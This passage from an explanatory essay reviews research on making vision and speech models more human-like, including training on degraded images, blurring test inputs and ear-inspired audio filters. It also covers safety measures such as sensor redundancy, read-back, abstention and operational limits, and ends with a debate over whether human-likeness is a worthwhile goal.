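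Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested whether such gains carry over to a different kind of task. In one experiment, 91 people learned by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each new picture. In another, 82 people learned which of two pictures earned more points. The researchers tried to predict these choices using networks made more human-like by three methods, including the one by Fel and colleagues and a forerunner of the odd-one-out method. None consistently improved the predictions, although two made the networks better at the tasks on average. A network can therefore improve at a task, and score higher on one measure of human-likeness, without predicting people's choices any better.

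### Training on blurred and degraded pictures

People begin learning to see as newborns, when their vision is blurred and has little contrast or colour, and they continue to see things in bad light and bad weather. Several teams have therefore trained networks on degraded images.

*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026), a conference abstract, compared two older convolutional networks with people on pictures that gradually emerged from heavy blur or noise. It measured how degraded a picture could be and still be recognised. Training on blurred pictures made the networks more tolerant of both blur and noise, while training on noisy pictures helped greatly with noise and a little with blur. Training on artificial snow, fog and rain helped less, apparently because those pictures were less severely degraded. With every kind of degraded picture, training made the limits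 of what the networks could recognise correlate better with people's limits, and noisy pictures had the largest effect.

The test covered only blur and noise, so it doesn't show which training would work best in real fog. The abstract doesn't report accuracy on clear pictures, so it is unknown whether, or how much, the training reduces it.

Training a model to rely more on shape can lower its accuracy, as Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They changed the blur, contrast and colour of the training pictures step by step to imitate human vision from birth to the age of 25. One version of this training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 70% and its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, compared with ordinary training. A more extreme version raised the shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage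 points, and the most extreme reached a shape bias of 90%. Changing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while changing blur alone gave 41%.

The most extreme version also did best at finding simple shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, identifying 36% of them, compared with 9% for the ordinary network and 15% for GPT-4o.

Degraded training may also make networks less dependent on misleading cues, such as the metal markers in the chest X-rays. In *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, networks started with grey, blurred pictures and gradually got sharper, more colourful ones. They did much better than ordinary networks when tested on pictures where a colour or type of corruption no longer matched the right answer as it had in training. Those tests used small, simple pictures, and nobody seems to have tried the method on the X-ray markers.

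### Blurring the picture without retraining

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that simply blurring the test pictures could make a network's errors more human-like. The study compared people's answers with those of a large version of CLIP on photographs with many kinds of distortion.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
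|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

The blur closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. It also removed CLIP's accuracy advantage over people, because CLIP could no longer use the fine detail that had helped it.

The participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, when vision mainly picks up coarse detail. Wolff and colleagues found that the blur that made the network's errors most like the participants' roughly matched this limit. Part of the original difference therefore came from giving the network detail that the participants had no time to see. A guard watching a live camera feed has longer to look, so the same blur would not necessarily make a system's errors more like the guard's.

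The experiment also weakens one argument for generative models. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to label pictures, had an error consistency of 0.31, which earlier researchers attributed to its generative training. But Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's input to the same size, CLIP reached 0.35 without generative training.

### Ear-like processing and broader training for speech

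Speech researchers have tried to imitate the ear more closely than a spectrogram does. In people, nerves running from the brainstem back to the cochlea adjust its response to sound. *BiEAR* (2026) imitates this feedback for two microphones by changing how sharply its filters separate frequencies according to how loud each band is. Engineers express this sharpness as

$$Q = \frac{\text{centre frequency}}{\text{bandwidth}}.$$

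A filter centred on 1,000 hertz covers a band 200 hertz wide with a $Q$ of 5, and 100 hertz wide with a $Q$ of 10. The system became better at locating several speakers in rooms it hadn't trained on. That could help a robot turn towards the right person, but it doesn't show whether transcription improved.

*An Efficient Neural Network for Modeling Human Auditory Neurograms for Speech* (2025) describes a network that predicts how auditory nerve fibres respond to speech. The researchers propose it as a first stage for other speech software. They judged it by how closely it matched an established model of the nerve, but a close match doesn't guarantee that software using the network will get fewer words wrong or make errors more like a human listener's.

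The gains described earlier in transcribing noisy and accented speech came mostly from training data. They don't show that the recognisers' remaining errors became more like people's. Whisper transcribed second-language speakers at least as accurately as human listeners did, but its transcripts differed from the listeners'.

Adversarial training comes closer to changing what a recogniser ignores, but the metamer experiments showed that it succeeds only partly.

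### Similarity scores and harm

These studies of more human-like models measured similarity to people, accuracy on collections of pictures, or both. None checked whether fewer people came to harm when a system was used in a hospital, a car or a school. Google DeepMind (2025), which employs several of the odd-one-out researchers, describes their method as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems. The method improved accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, which makes a practical benefit plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

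The Czech teenager's personal speech recogniser is the closest thing to evidence from actual use. It helped in conversation because it had been trained on that one voice, not because it heard as a person does.

### Adding sensors

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. But suppose that 1% of pedestrians appear in heavy dust, where each sensor misses half of them. Both would then miss

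$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25\%$$

of all pedestrians because of dust alone, or 25 in 10,000. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through dust more easily than light does, so it would be a better partner for the camera in those conditions.

More sensors don't help if the software mishandles what they detect, as Uber's did in the Tempe crash.

For speech, the extra information can be as simple as when the person starts and stops talking. Marking these points by hand reduced the recogniser's errors. A helper could replace the hand-marking by holding down a button while the Czech teenager speaks.

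### Reading back and showing what the system detected

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instruction so that the controller can correct a mishearing before anyone acts on it. Dictation software could do the same. If it reads back "do resume the tablets", a doctor who said "do not resume" can correct it. Reading numbers digit by digit, as "one five" or "five zero", would help because "fifteen" and "fifty" are as easy to confuse in a read-back as in the original. The doctor also has to listen, which becomes harder after dozens of correct read-backs, so it may be better to read back only drug names, doses and negations.

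Asking a person to confirm can also introduce an error, as when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus's signals. A safer rule would let the assistant's answer make the car more cautious, but require stronger evidence before the car passes a bus.

The best evidence that it helps to show people what a machine can detect comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which markers helped people guess what a robot could see. But the markers showed only where the robot's camera pointed, and a display in a car would also have to show how the software had interpreted the scene. An outline around a pedestrian shows the driver that the software has detected something there. A missing outline is a sign that the software may have missed the pedestrian, but it helps only if the driver has time to look for it.

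The display must also stay up to date. At Kenwood High School, reviewers looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal missed their message. If every copy of the alert had immediately changed to "cancelled", the principal might not have passed it on.

### Keeping the recording

A reader who suspects that a sentence in a transcript is invented can often find out by playing a few seconds of the recording. In the dictation study described earlier, transcriptionists who could listen to the recordings removed most of the errors. But the study didn't compare them with reviewers who had only the text, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from listening.

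Recordings of medical consultations contain private information, and checking them takes time. A clinic could reduce both the privacy risk and the checking time by linking each word in the transcript to its place in the recording, having staff replay only the words that affect treatment, and deleting the recording after a fixed period. If it deletes the recording as soon as the transcript is ready, nobody can check a disputed word later.

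### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can also hold back answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a recogniser gets 50 out of 1,000 commands wrong, an error rate of 5%, and engineers make it ask for a repeat on the 100 commands where its confidence is lowest. If those 100 include 35 of the errors, 15 remain among the other 900, an error rate of 1.7%. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 100 will include only about five of them, and the error rate will stay at about 5%.

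Engineers often check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. To decide which answers to withhold, they also need its confidence to be lower on the answers it gets wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

The evidence is mixed on whether a network's confidence is lower when it is about to make a mistake. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, networks' probabilities improved the combined answers, so they contained useful information about distorted photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the odd-one-out training also made networks less certain on the questions where people took longer. For choices between broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response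 times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. But these questions have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show whether the networks were less certain when they were about to make a mistake.

A machine's confidence is least reliable on the strange inputs where people and machines differ most. In the earlier examples, networks confidently label static as a cat, and a speech decoder can give a high probability to phrases it has invented. Multimodal models also rarely answer "unsure", and a car's software may fail to detect that glare has impaired its view.

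Declining to guess is useful only if something safe happens next. Caption software can print "[inaudible]" and carry on. A car on a freeway can't stop making decisions, so its engineers have to plan a response, such as slowing down early and alerting the driver while there is still time to take over.

### Restricting where and how a system operates

Operators can also keep a system away from conditions in which it often fails. This works best when someone can tell whether those conditions are present without relying on the system's perception. A driverless taxi company can keep its cars off a road by changing a map, and can stop service when a weather office warns of floods. A rule against entering construction zones gives less protection if the car first has to recognise the zone, as seemed to be the problem in Waymo's recall.

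Restrictions can also hide a flaw. The pneumonia network scored best at the two sources it had trained on, but those scores could come partly from recognising the source instead of the disease, so using it only there would not necessarily make it reliable. A hospital should test such a network on its own patients, with the markers covered, before deciding that the familiar setting is safe.

An operator can restrict what a system may do as well as where it works. A school could keep its gun detector but require a reviewer to confirm each alert before it reaches the police. This would delay the response to a real gun, perhaps by tens of seconds if reviewers work quickly.

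### Whether human-like perception is the right goal

Human-like perception could help a system handle situations it hasn't been tested on, and nobody can test it on everything it will meet. An engineer can't photograph every pedestrian carrying every object, so the network has to generalise from its examples. For many jobs the right answer is the one an attentive person would give, and a network that generalises as people do will usually give it. The odd-one-out training provides some support for this, because networks that had learned "dog" from some breeds were better after the training at recognising breeds they hadn't seen.

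Human-like errors should also be easier for the people nearby to anticipate, as Fel and colleagues argue. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that people better understood the models whose broad similarity judgments were closer to people's. Scores on ordinary benchmarks weren't significantly related to how well people understood a model. This suggests that accuracy alone won't make a system understandable, but six models is a very small sample, and understanding a model's features isn't the same as predicting its mistakes.

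The other side replies that a patient needs an accurate transcript, however the software produced it. On this view, engineers should measure how often a system fails, how bad the failures are and whether people can predict them, and pursue human-likeness only where it improves those results. Human-likeness may also conflict with accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger networks, longer training and other changes that usually raise accuracy made patch encoders' responses to image distortions less like people's. Fel and colleagues had found a similar trade-off among 84 networks, although their own training method avoided it.

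This conflict arises partly from how error consistency is calculated. A model scores higher when it makes the same mistakes as people, so a model that makes no mistakes scores zero. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on their test requires an accuracy of only 67%, which is lower than the 78% CLIP reached. A less accurate pedestrian detector is not preferable just because it misses the same pedestrians as the driver.

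This objection is strong against copying people's errors but weaker against copying their invariances. A network can learn that a dog in fog is still a dog without also learning to miss the dog, as a person might. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) likewise treats human-likeness as several properties that a model can have to different degrees, including how it judges similarity, which cues it uses and when it is uncertain. The odd-one-out method changed how networks group things and improved accuracy on average, whereas blurring the pictures imposed a limit of human eyesight and made CLIP less accurate. Engineers therefore have good reason to copy how people group things, but little reason to copy the limits of human eyesight. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves write that perfect alignment may not always be desirable, because human judgment has flaws and contradictions.

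The claim that human-like systems are easier to supervise needs a more direct test. Researchers could take two systems with the same accuracy, one more human-like than the other, and have people supervise each for several weeks. They would count the harmful errors the supervisors missed and ask them to predict which inputs each system would get wrong. If supervisors missed more harmful errors with the more human-like system because they made the same mistakes it did, that system would be the worse choice, even if they found it easier to understand.
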